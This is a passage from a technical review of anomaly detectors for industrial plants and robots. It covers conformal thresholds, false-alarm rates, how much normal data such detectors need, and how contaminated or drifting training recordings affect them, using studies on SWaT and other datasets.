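Even the minimum is optimistic. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have happened to collect, and each plant has only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the false-alarm rate that a particular set leads to. With *k* = (*n* + 1)*a*, rounded down, it is

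rate ~ Beta( *k*, *n* + 1 − *k* )

With the minimum amount of data, *k* is 1, and the chance that the real false-alarm rate is more than twice the promised one is about *e*⁻², or 14%. If the promised rate is one false alarm a week, roughly one plant in seven would get more than two. The relative spread of the rate is about 1/√(*na*), so reducing it to 10% takes 100 times the minimum data, or nearly two years of recording at one false alarm a week. Bates and colleagues also offer a correction that keeps the real rate at or below the promised one for, say, 90% of users. With 1,000 calibration scores, it raises the smallest possible *p* from about 0.001 to 0.0046, so the same promised rate takes between four and five times as much data.

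### Why false alarms come in clusters

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, warns that exchangeability fails when the order of the observations carries information. In a plant the order nearly always does, because a tank's level now is close to its level a second ago and an operating mode lasts for minutes or hours. The detector's windows also overlap, so two successive windows of 60 readings have 59 readings in common. For both reasons, a high score is likely to be followed by another.

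A plant might flush a filter for ten minutes once a week, and a network that checks one reading per second might predict badly during the flush. If all 600 readings from the flush score above the threshold and no others do, the false-alarm rate is 600 in 604,800, or about 0.1%. About 86 false alarms scattered over each day would give the same rate, but here the operator gets them in one weekly burst, when the cause is obvious.

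The guarantee also depends on whether the calibration data include a flush. A calibration week with a flush puts the threshold for rare alarms at or near the top of the flush's scores. Without one, the threshold is much lower, and the detector will raise an alarm every week. The 600 high scores come from a single event, so they provide much less evidence about the tail than 600 independent scores would. As with training data, the number of readings is a poor guide to whether there is enough data, and a week with 605,000 scores may be far too short.

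*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof that conformal thresholds still work for many dependent processes, though with a looser guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives more weight to the more relevant calibration scores. But this leaves fewer scores with much influence, which raises the lowest false-alarm rate that the detector can guarantee.

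Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues ran into this limit on SWaT in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). They averaged the data over ten-second steps and held back a tenth of it for calibration, about 5,000 scores from a six-day recording. By the formula, that is enough for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 5,000. In practice they could not go below 1 in 1,000, because the calibration set was small and exchangeability no longer held at higher thresholds. At ten-second steps, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. They note that in industry even one false alarm in six months can be too many.

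### Waiting for more evidence

One way to cut false alarms is to wait until several scores in a row are above the threshold. If scores were independent and the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, two high scores in a row would have a probability of one in a million, and requiring two would reduce false alarms from 86 a day to one every 12 days. The table compares this with a case in which the rate is still 0.1% but each high score has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so runs of high scores last ten seconds on average.

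| High scores required in a row | False alarms, independent scores | False alarms, ten-second runs | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 a day | 8.6 a day | none |
| 2 | 1 every 12 days | 7.8 a day | 1 second |
| 10 | practically never | 3.3 a day | 9 seconds |
| 60 | practically never | 1 every 58 days | 59 seconds |

If an alarm sounds only after the score has stayed above the threshold for a set time, this wait helps only when it is much longer than a typical run of false alarms. If the level in a tank rises half a millimetre a second, a one-minute wait uses up 30 mm of headroom. An attack that makes the score flicker above and below the threshold may never set off the alarm.

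A cumulative sum is better suited to small, lasting deviations. Quality engineers have used it since the 1950s. It adds up the amounts by which the scores exceed an allowance *k*, and never falls below zero:

*C*(*t*) = max( 0, *C*(*t*−1) + *s*(*t*) − *k* )

The alarm goes off when *C* passes a limit *h*. Suppose normal scores average 1, the allowance *k* is 1.5 and the limit is 20. An attack that raises the average score only to 2 might never cross a threshold for single readings, but it adds about 0.5 to the sum every second and raises an alarm after about 40 seconds. An attack that pushes the score to 12 raises one in about two seconds. The delay is roughly *h* divided by the amount by which the average score exceeds *k*. An attack that keeps the average below *k* will usually go unnoticed, while harmless but unfamiliar operation with scores around 2 will also raise the alarm. If scores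 are correlated, the limit again has to be higher than the one calculated for independent scores, which makes the delay longer.

Koistinen and colleagues went the opposite way and raised an alarm only when the score jumped. Their conformal threshold applies to the increase from one step to the next,

*c*(*t*) = max( 0, *s*(*t*) − *s*(*t*−1) )

so a long disturbance with a steady score sets off one alarm at the start instead of hundreds. On SWaT's 2015 recordings this found 20 of the 41 attacks, against 15 with a threshold on the score itself. F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.03, because it counts every later reading in an attack as a miss. The low F1 is mostly an artefact of counting readings instead of attacks, but the 20 are slightly flattering too. The attacks fill about 5,500 ten-second steps, so at a rate of 1 in 1,000 about five false alarms would fall inside them by luck. The method is also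 poorly placed to catch an attack that raises the score gradually.

### Thresholds tuned on labelled attacks

Koistinen and colleagues got the F1 of 0.77 by trying thresholds on a labelled evaluation set and keeping the best one. They call the result an "unsupervised operating point". The network may have trained without labels, but the threshold is also part of the detector, and setting it this way required knowing when the attacks happened. A plant that has never been attacked has no such attack labels, so its threshold can't be set this way. If the evaluation set is also the test set, the reported F1 is the best the detector could have scored on those particular attacks, and we should expect a lower score on new ones.

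Correia and colleagues properly report the F1 score for their own threshold (0.70) alongside the best possible F1 score (0.72), and point out that finding the best threshold requires labels. The difference is small in this case.

A threshold tuned for F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. The detector in the earlier table of made-up results has a recall of 0.75 and raises 10 false alarms in 880 normal readings. A higher threshold might cut its recall to 0.60 and its false alarms to 1 in 10,000 normal readings. When 12% of readings come from attacks, the lower threshold has the better F1, 0.82 against 0.75. When attacks are a hundred times rarer, the lower threshold's F1 drops to 0.13, while the higher threshold's is still 0.71. A threshold tuned on a test set with many attacks would therefore be too low for a real plant, where attacks are rarer.

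Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 can produce a detector that flags nearly everything. On a test set where 12.14% of readings are labelled as attacks, a detector that always raises an alarm has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22. When Koistinen and colleagues gave their neural network only summaries of SWaT's network traffic, its best F1 was also 0.22. The threshold that gave this score flagged 88% of normal steps and was counted as detecting 36 attacks.

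Labels can also influence tuning in less obvious ways, such as when someone tries several window lengths, smoothing settings or quantiles and reports the one that did best on the attacks. Correia and colleagues say that such a search is impossible in real use, and they based their window length on how long the normal signals stay correlated with their own past values. The spacecraft detector's settings were also fixed in advance.

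### Robots calibrated on successful runs

When a robot repeats a task, each attempt can count as one observation, which avoids the problem of correlation between readings. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which uses this approach and needs no examples of failure to monitor robot arms that have learned a task by imitating people.

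FAIL-Detect first computes a score at every step. For the version that did best, Xu and colleagues trained a flow on the camera images and the robot's state from successful demonstrations. The score is the squared length of the flow's output, ‖*Z*‖², which is large when the situation is unlike the demonstrations.

The threshold changes over the course of the task, since a score that is normal while the arm is grasping may be unusual while it is moving. Xu and colleagues average the scores of some successful runs at each step to get a mean curve, then record each remaining successful run's largest deviation from that curve. A quantile of these deviations sets the height of the threshold above the curve. Because each run contributes a single number, only the runs have to be exchangeable, and *a* is the chance that a successful run triggers a false alarm at any point.

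Xu and colleagues set *a* at 5%, which requires at least 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 runs. In simulation they had more than enough. For a task where an arm puts a square nut on a peg, for instance, they had 269 runs for the mean and 629 for the deviations. On real robots, which folded a towel or wiped up a spill, they had between 12 and 23 for the deviations. With 12 runs, the ranking argument cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 13, or 7.7%, so the 5% guarantee did not apply to some of these thresholds. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly 19 successful runs for each task. That is enough for the average guarantee, but by the formula of Bates and colleagues there is still a 14% chance that the real rate is above 10%.

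Most of the difference between 19 runs and 605,000 readings comes from how many false alarms people accept. If a run takes two minutes, one false alarm in 20 successful runs means one every 40 minutes of work. A water plant could copy the method by treating each day as a run and keeping only its highest score. The block-maxima method that *FourStat* describes similarly fits a curve to the highest score in each block. Limiting false alarms to one day in seven would then take at least six calibration days. The recording would be about as long as before, but whole days are much closer to exchangeable than seconds are.

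FAIL-Detect was moderately accurate. Xu and colleagues measure accuracy by averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing would get 50%. With the best score for each task, accuracy reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Identifying the best score requires labelled failures, so choosing one in advance would probably give slightly lower accuracy. FAIL-Detect took about 0.04 seconds a step, while a rival that samples 256 possible actions took 1.45 seconds and usually detected failures only after a successful run would have finished.

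The threshold still worked when the researchers moved a simulated camera by 10 cm. It did much worse on the real robots when the towel started crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, or was green instead of white or grey. Most scoring methods lost accuracy with thresholds set under ordinary conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but it requires collecting those runs first.

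*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) filters out harmless changes in a separate step. Its detector, FIDeL, flags anomalies using a conformal threshold set from expert demonstrations. A model that interprets images then discards any anomaly that doesn't threaten the task, such as a change in the background. This step needs a camera view that shows the harmless cause, which a water plant's level, flow and pressure readings don't provide.

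## How much normal data is enough

It is hard to give a single figure for how much data a detector needs, because engineers use normal recordings for three purposes, and the amount needed for each depends on different factors.

| Purpose | What decides the amount | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the nominal model | How varied normal behaviour is, and how much the network's design already assumes | Distinct examples of each situation |
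| Setting the threshold | How many false alarms the operators will accept | Normal scores or runs kept out of training |
| Covering the operating modes | How rarely the rarest legitimate routine happens | Calendar time |

A recording can be long enough for one purpose and far too short for another. For example, SWaT's normal recording may have plenty of readings for fitting a model, but it includes only one start-up.

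### One to 512 hours on a test bench

Correia and colleagues measured how their detector, TeVAE, improves with more data. Their recordings come from a Mercedes-Benz test bench that runs an electric drive unit and its battery for long periods to simulate wear. The bench repeats eight standard driving patterns, called drive cycles, each lasting 5 to 30 minutes. Two runs of the same cycle can look quite different because the battery's voltage, temperature and charge depend on how it was used beforehand.

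The study used 13 signals, including speed, torque, current, voltage and temperature, sampled twice a second. The test bench's engineers helped choose them from hundreds. The full training set has 2,785 recordings, or 512 hours of driving. The study trained the network on the first 6, 44 and 348 recordings (1, 8 and 64 hours) and on the full set. Each time, it held back a fifth of the data and used the highest anomaly score on that fifth as the alarm threshold.

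The test set has 745 recordings. The powertrain behaved normally in 698 of them, and engineers staged a fault in the other 47. They set the wrong wheel diameter in 16, turned off energy recovery in 8, replaced the battery with a simulator in 15, and weakened the cooling in 8. The detector flags a recording if any of its scores exceeds the threshold. The results below are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

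| Hours of data | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with the best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 512 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Judging by the F1 column, the detector needs about 64 hours of normal data, but the network's scores separate faulty recordings from normal ones about as well with 8 hours as with more. The last column shows this by using the best possible threshold, which can only be found with labels. The small differences in that column between 8, 64 and 512 hours are not much larger than the variation between training runs.

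Eight hours is very little data for a network of this size. After Correia and colleagues held back a fifth, they had roughly 300 to 400 overlapping windows of about two minutes each to train a network whose encoder alone has millions of weights. Even one hour gave a usable model, with TeVAE reaching an F1 score of 0.61. Six other variational autoencoders trained on all 512 hours scored between 0.49 and 0.66 with their best thresholds, so on this bench the choice of network mattered at least as much as a 512-fold difference in data.

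### Most of the extra hours went into the threshold

Correia and colleagues attribute the poor results on small training sets to the threshold, because a few held-back recordings give a poor estimate of how high normal scores can go. The ranking argument behind conformal calibration provides a numerical check on this explanation. If the threshold is the highest score among *n* held-back recordings, a new normal recording has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding it. The table compares this prediction with the share of normal test recordings that the detector flagged, calculated from its precision and recall. The comparison assumes that the researchers held back whole recordings.

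| Hours of data | Recordings held back | Predicted false alarms | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | about 45% |
| 8 | 9 | 10% | about 15% |
| 64 | 70 | 1.4% | about 1.4% |
| 512 | 557 | 0.2% | about 0.3% |

The agreement is closer than one could expect, and in the first row it is partly luck, because with a single held-back recording the real rate could have been almost anything. Still, the number of recordings held back accounts for nearly all of the fall in false alarms, without any improvement in the network.

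Recall got worse with more data because the highest of 557 scores is usually higher than the highest of nine, so fewer faults exceed it. The average alarm delay also rose, from 299 seconds with 8 hours of data to 418 seconds with 512 hours, partly because each missed fault was counted as a delay lasting to the end of the recording.

These results suggest that dividing the data differently could reduce the amount needed. With its best threshold, the 8-hour model detected 61% of the faults and flagged about 0.3% of the normal recordings. The 512-hour model, with a threshold set on the held-back fifth of its data (about 100 hours), detected 57% at about the same rate of false alarms. An engineer might therefore do as well with 8 hours for fitting the model and 100 for setting the threshold, about a fifth of the full set. Correia and colleagues did not test this, and they recommend the largest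 set for real use because it gave the highest precision.

Even 512 hours may not be enough to set the threshold. A false-alarm rate of 0.3% of normal recordings means roughly one false alarm every 55 hours of driving. Faults make up 6.3% of the test recordings, and Correia and colleagues estimate that the real share is much lower. If one recording in a thousand were faulty, only about 15% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 92% in the test. To improve on that without missing more faults, they would need a better model as well as a better threshold.

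### How far the result carries

The bench is unusually well suited to training on little data because it repeats the same eight cycles. Forty-four recordings are enough for five or six runs of each cycle if the bench mixes them evenly. Six recordings cannot include all eight cycles, so the improvement between one hour of data and eight may come partly from adding the missing cycles and partly from having more examples of the others. The data also exclude charging and idle periods, which a detector for the bench's whole working life would have to learn.

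The study covers one powertrain, one kind of network and four kinds of fault. People who knew the machine chose the 13 signals it uses, far fewer than SWaT or the Pepper robot has. The study doesn't show whether systems with more variables need more data. They may not, since many of the variables may move together.

The choice of training sets adds another uncertainty, because the researchers always took the earliest recordings, so the largest set covers the longest period as well as the most driving. On a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the network did slightly worse with 512 hours than with 64. That could be chance, or the older and newer recordings may differ because the battery had aged. The researchers trained the network three times on the same recordings, which shows how much the random seed matters but not how the results would change with a different eight hours of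 recordings.

Still, the study is direct evidence against the simplest form of the complaint. A large neural network learned a useful model of a real machine from a working day of recordings. Most of the additional data was needed to find how high scores on normal data can go, and a simpler model would need it too.

### Waiting for rare routines

On a test bench an engineer can run every cycle on demand. In a plant, some routines happen only when something calls for them, such as a clogged filter, a storm or a change of supplier. If a routine happens at random, independently of when it last happened, with an average gap of *g* days, the chance that a recording of *T* days contains no example of it is

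*P*(absent) = *e*^(−*T*/*g*)

For a routine that happens once a month on average, a seven-day recording gives *e*^(−7/30), or 79%. To bring the chance below 5%, the recording has to last

*T* = *g* × ln 20 ≈ 3*g*

which is about 90 days. The rule of thumb is to record for three times the average gap.

One example of a routine is rarely enough, because the network needs at least one to learn from and the engineer needs another to see how high the routine scores on data the network has not trained on. Plants also have more than one rare routine. The table shows how long a recording must be to meet each requirement with 95% probability, for routines that happen once a month on average.

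| Requirement | Days of recording |
|---|---|
| One routine, at least once | 90 |
| One routine, at least twice | 142 |
| One routine, at least five times | 275 |
| Ten separate routines, each at least once | 158 |

Knowledge of the plant can shorten these times, but faster sampling and a simpler model do not. If the routine happens on a fixed date each month, a seven-day recording that starts on a random day misses it 77% of the time, but a 30-day recording is certain to include it. Better still, operators can run the routine on purpose while recording, as long as the staged run resembles a real one.

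Many plants already have years of stored readings, so their operators don't have to wait 90 days for new ones. Instead, they have to check the old recordings, because a longer stretch is more likely to contain an unnoticed fault or readings from before the plant changed.

An engineer can also start with a short recording and add to it later. With ten such routines, seven days of data will miss about eight. The detector will probably raise a false alarm the first time each of these happens. If an operator recognises the routine and someone adds it to the training data, the alarm need not recur. Eight unnecessary alarms over the first few months may be acceptable in a plant where a person checks each one. They would be much more disruptive if an alarm shut the plant down automatically.

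### Pretrained models and five windows of normal data

Researchers have recently tried to avoid the need for long recordings by starting from a time-series foundation model, a network already trained to forecast or reconstruct time series from many fields. In *Normality Constraint Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt such models to a new system with only five normal samples. They argue that adaptation is necessary because a model that has learned so many patterns can often predict anomalies as well as normal readings, which leaves no large residuals to detect.

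Their method leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small add-on:

1. The pretrained network cuts each normal window into short patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, *z*.
2. A calculation closely related to PCA finds the 16 main directions in these lists.
3. The add-on moves each *z* along each direction *v* towards a value that suits normal data, and averages the 16 results.
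4. It makes a forecast or reconstruction from the adjusted numbers and mixes it with the original output.

The move along one direction is

*z̃* = *z* + *β* ( *α* − *v*ᵀ*z* ) *v*

Here *vᵀz* is the patch's current position along *v*, *α* is the target position, and *β* sets how far the patch moves toward it. With *β* = 1 the patch lands exactly on *α*. The add-on calculates *α* and *β* separately for each patch. The output for an abnormal patch should look too normal, and its residual should therefore be larger. The score also includes a measure of how badly the adjusted patches fit the normal ones. The add-on has about 14,000 weights on average and takes around two seconds to train.

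Zhou and colleagues use "sample" to mean one input window, and they tested window lengths from 32 to 512 readings. SWaT has one reading a second, so five windows of 512 readings cover about 43 minutes of data.

They measure success with VUS-PR, which averages precision over all levels of recall and allows some leeway about when an anomaly starts and ends. A perfect detector would score 1. The table shows some of their results on SWaT.

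| Pretrained model | No SWaT data | With the add-on and five windows |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| TTM | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| MOMENT | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Chronos | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Time-MoE | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Four deep detectors that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch on SWaT scored between 0.15 and 0.22. At first glance, a pretrained model with five windows does much better than detectors trained on 495,000 readings.

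The scores in the middle column make this less convincing as evidence about data needs. Chronos and Time-MoE scored about 0.6 without any data from the plant, and the five windows hardly improved their scores. Three other models, pretrained with artificial anomalies, scored between 0.57 and 0.60 without SWaT data, and adapting them on five samples lowered their scores. If a model can detect the attacks this well without any example of the plant's normal behaviour, the test is weak evidence of how much normal data is needed.

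The large gains came from models that had done very badly. Without adaptation, TTM usually gave attacked readings lower anomaly scores than normal ones, and it got 0.25 on a ranking measure where guessing gets 0.5. This may be because many attacks hold readings steady, which makes them easy to predict. The add-on raised the figure to 0.82. The gains were much smaller on recordings from another water system, with 44 variables, where the adapted models scored between 0.22 and 0.28, compared with 0.18 to 0.24 before adaptation and 0.16 to 0.22 for detectors trained from scratch.

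Zhou and colleagues drew the five windows at random from the whole training set, so the windows could come from five different days. Somebody still had to make that long recording and check that it was normal. An engineer with only 43 minutes of data from a new plant would instead have five neighbouring windows, quite possibly all from the same operating mode. Even random draws give poor coverage. If a mode takes up 5% of the running time, five short windows drawn at random have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of all missing it.

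Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of windows from 1 to 20. One window was enough for a clear improvement on the unadapted models, and the gains diminished after five to ten. They support this with a proof that the error in the estimated directions shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of patches. Five windows of 16 patches each give an *N* of 80, and 1/√80 is 0.11. But that figure leaves out the constants in the proof, which could be large. The proof also treats the patches as independent, whereas patches from the same few minutes of plant data are usually very alike, so 80 of them contain less information than 80 independent patches would.

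Pretraining also takes a lot of data, but the model's developer collects it once for everybody, which saves each plant the work. Time-MoE's developers used 300 billion time points, roughly 12,000 times the number of values in SWaT's normal recording. Pretraining can teach a model about trends, cycles and noise in general, but not whether a particular sequence of valve movements is legitimate at one particular plant, so the plant's normal data still has to cover its operating modes.

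The five windows also don't include any data for setting a threshold, because VUS-PR doesn't need one. An operator would have to record that data separately.

### Simulated faults on real recordings

Simulation can also make up for a lack of recorded faults. In *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing*, Gao, Lan and colleagues (2026) do this by generating 48,000 pairs of artificial time series. Each series is a window of 256 readings of a single variable. The two series in a pair are the same except that one contains an anomaly, which may affect isolated points, a repeating pattern or a trend.

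From these pairs, one network learns to describe an anomaly separately from its background. A second learns what change *r* such an anomaly would make to a given background. The researchers then take a real window *x* from the system they want to monitor and make a faulty copy of it:

*x*ₐ = *x* + *r*

The change depends on *x*, so the same kind of anomaly looks different in a quiet window and a busy one. Finally, they train a small detector on the real windows and the faulty copies to mark which readings were altered. This is ordinary classification, but it needs no labelled faults from the real system.

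The method averaged a VUS-PR of 0.47 over nine sets of recordings. The same type of detector averaged 0.34 when trained on simpler artificial disturbances, and an autoencoder built from the same kind of network averaged 0.24.

The method still uses normal recordings, since Gao and colleagues take the whole training set of each system as the real windows. In one experiment on measurements from internet services, they limited each of 17 series to 100 windows, when about 1,250 were available on average, and VUS-PR fell from 0.49 to 0.34. That is still twice what the autoencoder achieved with the full training sets. These recordings come from computers, so the size of the loss in a plant could be quite different.

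Increasing the number of simulated pairs from 5,000 to 48,000 raised the average VUS-PR from 0.40 to 0.47, but F1 stopped improving at 10,000 pairs. Larger sets also meant more training steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The full set took only about three hours of computing, and the smallest took 24 minutes.

The published F1 scores do not account for the data needed to set a threshold. For each series, Gao and colleagues tried 1,500 thresholds and kept the one that performed best against the test labels. Simulated faults could not fully replace those labels, because they would show only how many simulated faults a threshold catches. Operators would still need normal recordings to measure how often it raises false alarms.

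A more serious limit for plants is that the method treats each variable separately. To monitor several, Gao and colleagues train one detector per variable and combine the scores, for example by taking the highest. This worked well on recordings from servers and spacecraft. But the method doesn't model relations between variables, as they acknowledge, so it would miss a fault like the one in the earlier example of two flow meters on the same pipe.

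The simulated anomalies also have to resemble the real ones. For each collection, the researchers removed whichever of the three kinds of simulated anomaly was closest to the real ones and kept the total the same by adding more of the other two. The average VUS-PR fell from 0.47 to 0.40. Learning from simulated faults therefore brings back part of the difficulty of listing faults in advance.

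## Whether the recordings are clean and stay representative

Recordings long enough to capture a plant's rare routines also capture more unnoticed faults, and the same formula applies to both. If an unnoticed fault happens every 90 days on average, a seven-day recording has a 93% chance of containing none. The chance falls to 37% over 90 days, long enough to be fairly sure of recording a monthly routine, and to 5% over 275 days, enough for five examples of that routine.

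Training data is contaminated when engineers take it to be normal but it contains faulty or attacked readings. Even in the Yahoo collection, which researchers commonly use as a test set, Gao and colleagues found anomalies in the training portion of 122 of the 259 series.

If the training recordings contain faults, the network may learn to treat them as normal. Suppose 1% of the training windows are faulty and the squared error on each is 100 times that on a normal window. The faulty windows then account for about half of the total loss (0.01 × 100 against 0.99 × 1), so training can reduce the loss as much by learning the faults as by improving on all the normal windows together.

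Contamination can also spoil the threshold. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold so that 0.1% of the held-back scores exceed it, but the highest 1% of those scores come from a fault. Then 90% of the fault's scores are below the threshold. If the same fault happens again, the detector will miss most of it, however good the network is.

### Eleven detectors with attacks in their training data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the first kind of damage on SWaT. They trained eleven detectors on normal readings, then retrained them after adding attacked readings as if they were normal. The additions came to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal data. For most of the detectors, 1% was about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of plant time. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and used uncontaminated labelled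 data to set a new threshold after each training run.

| Detector | What the score measures | Tuning | Training time (seconds) | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 readings | 216 configurations | 140 | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a reading is compared with its neighbours | Near default | 37 | 0.876 | 0.660 |
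| Angle-based detector | Spread of the angles to nearby readings | Near default | 250 | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 426 configurations | 117 | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | Near default | 264 | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | Tuned | 17 | 0.814 | 0.068 |
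| PCA | Error in rebuilding one reading | Tuned | 1.5 | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | How rare each variable's value is | Near default | 4 | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Clustering | Distance to large clusters | Near default | 7 | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate a reading | Near default | 4.5 | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | Near default | 6 | 0.726 | 0.126 |

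The LSTM autoencoder had the best F1 with clean data, but its F1 fell to 0.44 with 1% of randomly chosen attacked readings. The F1 scores of the three detectors that compare a reading with its neighbours fell further, to between 0.31 and 0.40. The plain autoencoder's F1 declined gradually, to 0.57 at 10%. PCA's F1 never dropped by more than 0.045, so its lowest score was about 0.77.

These differences fit how the detectors work. The nearest-neighbour score depends on the fifth-nearest training reading, so five recorded examples of an attack can be enough to make that attack look normal. If 1% of the readings lie a distance *d* from the rest, they add only about 0.01 × *d*² to the variance in that direction, which is usually too little for PCA to keep it as a component. A large network has enough weights to learn rare patterns as well as common ones, and doing so lowers its squared loss.

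Contamination didn't make the isolation forest worse, but that stability isn't worth much, because the forest missed 42% of attacked readings even when its training data was clean, compared with 31% for PCA and 20% for the LSTM autoencoder. The choice between PCA and the autoencoder depends on how far an engineer trusts the recording. On these figures, PCA would do better on average than the autoencoder if the chance of 1% contamination exceeded about one in six.

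Ozbek and colleagues also tried adding to the training data only the attacked readings closest to the average normal reading, which a person would perhaps most easily overlook. This usually did less harm at low percentages, but at 10% it badly damaged some neighbour-based detectors. Adding random noise to normal readings made little difference at the one strength they tested. Someone could also corrupt training data on purpose, so a plant needs to protect its archive as well as its controllers.

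### How far these results apply

The random additions were harsher than most accidental contamination would be. A real archive might contain one or two unnoticed faults. Ozbek and colleagues drew from all of SWaT's attacks, and at 1% they added roughly one reading for every 20 seconds of attack. They tested most of the detectors on other seconds of the same attacks. A detector trained on an archive with one unnoticed fault would probably miss that fault and others like it, but it might still catch the rest.

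The researchers acknowledge that the test was too easy in another respect. They set each threshold with clean, labelled examples of attacks, which a new plant doesn't have. A plant that held back part of a contaminated archive to set the threshold could suffer both kinds of damage.

Ozbek and colleagues studied a single plant, and their comparison between detectors is also uneven. They spent far more effort tuning the two neural networks than the other detectors, and chose the final settings partly by how well the networks withstood contamination. To save computing, they trained five of the other detectors on only 50,000 readings.

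The data splits differ too. The LSTM autoencoder was trained on SWaT's normal recording and tested on the second half of the attack recording. The other ten detectors used a random split, which can put one second in the training set and the next in the test set. Ozbek and colleagues describe the data for this split as a mixture of both recordings, but its 449,919 readings match the number that Park, Han and colleagues (2026) list in *COMET* for the attack recording alone. If the data came only from that recording, the ten simpler detectors learned normal behaviour from the gaps between attacks, while the LSTM autoencoder had the harder task of applying what it learned from one recording to another.

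The LSTM's fall may also be exaggerated because the added readings came from the whole attack recording, so some could be in the half used for testing. They were also scattered seconds joined end to end, whereas a real fault would leave continuous readings. The study is good evidence that a small amount of contamination can ruin a detector that looks excellent on clean data, but weaker evidence that neural networks in general are more fragile than PCA.

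### Short and clean, or long and doubtful

Other experiments found smaller losses. Boggia and colleagues trained an attention network on water-quality measurements, both with and without the anomalies that made up 1.43% of the training data. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With the anomalies included, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.63. On credit card transactions with 0.19% anomalies, it fell only from 0.24 to 0.23, which is within the variation between training runs.

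Boggia and colleagues also tried loss functions that should give outliers less influence. The Huber loss squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones. It scored 0.60 on the contaminated water data, no better than the squared loss. A loss that tolerates small shifts in timing scored 0.70. They recommend trying alternatives when anomalies are unavoidable, but their results don't support any one alternative across both datasets.

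Baumgartner and colleagues, who developed the temporal-conditioned normalizing flows described earlier, conclude that shorter recordings with good examples of normal behaviour are generally better training data than longer ones that may contain unnoticed anomalies. They base this judgement on many datasets, but they did not vary length and contamination separately, and they leave the effect of different contamination levels to future work. However, some anomalies in the training data improved detection on artificial series with little structure, such as random walks, probably because the added variety kept the flow from overfitting.

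An engineer could instead clean a long recording. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest checking which training readings a trained flow assigns low probability. In one server's data, a single outlying point was a spike at the start of the recording. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes tracking how closely an autoencoder's output matches each data point during the first passes through the training data. The engineer can then train any ordinary detector on the cleaned data.

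Both methods pick out unusual data, which can include rare but legitimate routines. If a plant's recording contains one start-up and one unnoticed fault, an automatic filter may well delete both. The detector would then raise a false alarm at the next start-up. Someone who knows the plant has to check what the filter picks out, which is feasible for a few dozen events but not for half a million individual readings.

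### SWaT changes between its own recordings

Even a perfectly clean recording can go out of date. Drift is a lasting change in normal behaviour after training. Moriano and colleagues define it as a change in the joint distribution of the readings *X* and their labels *Y*, which here are normal or faulty:

*P*ₜ(*X*, *Y*) ≠ *P*ₜ₊₁(*X*, *Y*)

Sometimes only the mix of readings changes. For example, a waterworks may run its pumps harder in summer, which produces unfamiliar readings and false alarms. In other cases the meaning of a reading changes. If a stronger pump replaces an old one, a flow that was normal before may now indicate a blockage, and a detector trained only on the old pump will miss it.

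Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, noticed that many SWaT variables behave differently in the normal and attack recordings. The attacks could explain some of that. Turrin, Erba and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets*, therefore removed the attacked readings and compared the rest. For each sensor, let *F*(*x*) be the share of readings at or below *x*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two recordings:

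*D* = max | *F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*) |

A sensor counted as unchanged if *D* was below 0.20 and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 6 of SWaT's 25 sensors passed. The test is strict because, with hundreds of thousands of readings, even a tiny difference is significant. But 69 of 84 sensors passed it on WADI, a water distribution system built by the same institute, so SWaT does seem unusually changeable.

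Turrin and colleagues also compared the actuators and found that only 53% of the combinations of pump and valve settings in the attack recording also occur in the normal recording. This percentage counts each combination once, whether it lasts a few seconds or hours, and the attacks themselves may have caused some of the new combinations. When the researchers compared sensors only within the shared combinations, none of the 25 sensors passed on average.

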